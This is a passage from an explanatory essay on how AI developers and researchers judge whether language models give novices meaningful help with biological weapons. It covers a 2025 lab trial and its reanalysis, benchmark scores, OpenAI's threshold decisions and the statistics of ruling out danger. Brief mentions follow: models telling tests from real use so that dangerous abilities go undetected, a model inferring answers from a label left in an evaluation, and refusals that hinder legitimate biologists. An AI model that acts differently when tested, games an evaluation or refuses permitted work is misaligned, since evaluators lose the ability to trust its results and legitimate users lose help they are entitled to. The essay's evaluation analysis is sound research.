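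- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks put the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from using models, because few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete them. Biology experts and skilled forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rates the trial found, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

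The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect the planners and forecasters had expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Saying that models gave novices "no uplift" would overstate the finding, much as a comparison based on three Atari runs would overstate its result.

### Why the models did so much better on questions

The VCT tests the model alone, while in the trial a novice had to notice a problem, describe it, judge the answer and carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter or what to ask next. The VCT also supplies the candidate answers, so the model only has to recognise the true ones.

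Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a picture can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because physical technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, so underuse alone can't explain the low success rates.

The main outcome also required success at all three core tasks, so someone who failed one failed overall, however much a model had helped with the other two. As in the cyberattack examples, doing better on most steps may hardly change the chance of completing all of them.

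Many readers took the result as evidence that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain only by doing lab work, is important. A later reanalysis suggests that bad advice was also a major cause. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the models. They examined the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the practical work.

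The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having made the first of these choices correctly, because the right materials were among those they requested. But many had requested several options and then used the wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Since 12 people completed the task, the success rate at the practical stage rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The lower rate had made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

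The 41% may be too high for novices in general. People who got the plan right were probably more careful or more able than the others, and might also have had steadier hands. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how those with a faulty plan would have done with a good one. Still, the reanalysis weakens the claim that only a lack of practical skill held the novices back.

### Skilled users and later models

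The difference matters for predicting the effects of newer models, because better advice can remove the errors that bad advice caused, even though it can't fully replace practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and gave better answers to badly worded questions. They expect that new trials could find more uplift.

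No comparable lab trial with 2026 models seems to have been published by early December 2026, but question scores have continued to rise. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model released that summer achieved record results on several biology tests. Those results show an increase in the models' knowledge, but they don't measure how much more a novice could do with the models' help.

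The trial also provides little evidence about skilled users, because it excluded them. A model could be far more useful to a trained biologist than to a beginner, because the biologist can spot wrong answers, ask precise questions and carry out the replies competently. It could also be less useful, because the biologist already knows much of what it offers. Settling the question would require a trial with trained people in both groups.

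Automation may also reduce the practical skill a user needs. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the equipment. People still built the lab, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its breakdowns. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a lab. But it suggests that a barrier measured in 2025, with people doing everything by hand, may change.

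### How developers turn mixed results into a decision

In May 2025, a month before the lab trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached its threshold, which was giving significant help with weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic had not established that the model reached this threshold.

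According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor in the decision was Anthropic's own written trial, which found notable uplift when novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. They describe earlier trials of this kind as very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models available in the 2025 lab trial. The lab result doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because the trial tested practical work instead of planning and didn't rule out a moderate effect.

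Other companies made similar decisions. OpenAI put ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and use other software, in its "High" category for biological risk as a precaution. According to the product's system card, the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes in more detail how the company reached the same rating in September 2026. The High level again concerns help to novices, this time with creating known biological threats. OpenAI assumes that lab skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it ran four tests of it. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

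| Test | Threshold, from expert scores | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as above their thresholds and concluded that it should treat the model as High. It did not average the scores. Astra's unadjusted scores average 52.2% and the thresholds average 50.4%, so averaging would have made the model look borderline. It would also have let a poor result on published protocols offset a strong one in virology, even though a novice could still use the virology help.

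The count of three depends on how OpenAI handled refusals, since Astra passed only two tests without any adjustment. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra declined to give a full answer to 16 of the 60 questions, and OpenAI counted all 16 as correct to get an upper bound on its ability. That is generous, but Astra would also pass if those questions were excluded. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%, which is above the threshold.

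The thresholds in the table were set in different ways. Three are based on roughly the 80th percentile of individual experts, a score that about one expert in five would beat. For the unpublished protocols, the sample was only 12 scientists, so the threshold is close to the third-best score among them. The 80% threshold for tacit knowledge comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question, which tends to be more accurate than a typical expert's answer. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative and may retire them.

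A higher level, "Critical", covers models that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI ran four other tests for this level, in which Astra had to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need to be treated as Critical.

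That conclusion relies on thresholds that OpenAI calls preliminary. For three new tests, OpenAI based the thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and said they were difficult to set. It had just retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model could infer part of the answer from a label left in the software. A low score on a new test is some reassurance, but nobody yet knows how closely performance on these prediction tasks reflects the ability to design something dangerous.

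OpenAI added more exploratory tests for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes the company's description of one, in which the model had to carry out several weeks of lab work in simulation. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning. In another exercise, two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for new threats, and judged it weak at combining known ideas creatively. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so their judgment is less informative about what a specialist could get from the model.

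### What it takes to rule out a threshold

Suppose that a model must be able to explain why common lab procedures fail in order to help a novice make a biological weapon. A model that can't do this is then below the threshold, provided that the evaluators made a serious effort to draw out its best performance. But having this ability doesn't put a model above the threshold, because it may lack something else it needs.

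Evaluators could rule out the danger for early models because those models failed such tests. Once a model passes them all, evaluators can no longer rule out the danger, but the results don't prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic was in roughly this position in 2025. A company can then apply the safeguards, as Anthropic did, or look for a harder test that a dangerous model would still have to pass, most obviously a lab trial.

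Researchers need many participants to rule out danger with a lab trial. If ten novices all fail a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence). Researchers would need about 300 failures and no successes to show that the rate is below 1%. When some people succeed even without AI, as in the 2025 trial, researchers have to compare a group with AI to a group without it. If 6.6% of each group could complete the core tasks, a trial with about 230 people per group, three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, would have only an even chance of ruling out that AI doubles the success rate.

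Researchers also have to decide, on grounds other than statistics, how large an effect they need to exclude. Hong and colleagues suggest that a gain of more than 2.6 times on a typical task is unlikely. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many people might try, how often they would succeed without AI, and how much harm a success would do.

A trial's results also apply only to the conditions tested. To rule out danger for as long as a model is available, a company has to allow for users becoming more skilled with it and for others building tools around it. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

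### Do the tests exaggerate the threat or miss it?

Some critics think people read too much into the question scores. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such scores are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. Some developers also accept the distinction. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the VCT as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The 2025 trial supports this criticism, since models that beat most virologists on questions gave novices little measurable help with the full set of core tasks.

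Even success in that trial would not have shown that someone could make a dangerous virus, because the organisers supplied a working lab and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could have set up a lab or completed such a project without more expertise or resources.

Defenders of the question tests can reply that developers use them to decide on precautions, not to estimate the probability of an attack. Safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary do harm, for example when refusals hinder legitimate biologists. But a company that waits for proof of uplift may get it only after the model is in wide use, or after people have copied a model whose parameters are public. This reply justifies acting on a high score, but not describing the score as a measurement of danger.

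Other critics worry that reassuring results miss the threat. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only basic lab skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Consistent with their argument, more than half of the trial's internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model, a task the organisers had expected to be hard for beginners.

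But that result also shows why risk and uplift need separate measurements. If beginners can learn a technique from videos, it may be more dangerous than people assumed, even if AI adds little to that danger. In contrast, few people completed the DNA-assembly task, partly because the models made mistakes. A model that gave correct advice could make a much larger difference on that task, and an average gain over all five tasks would partly hide it.
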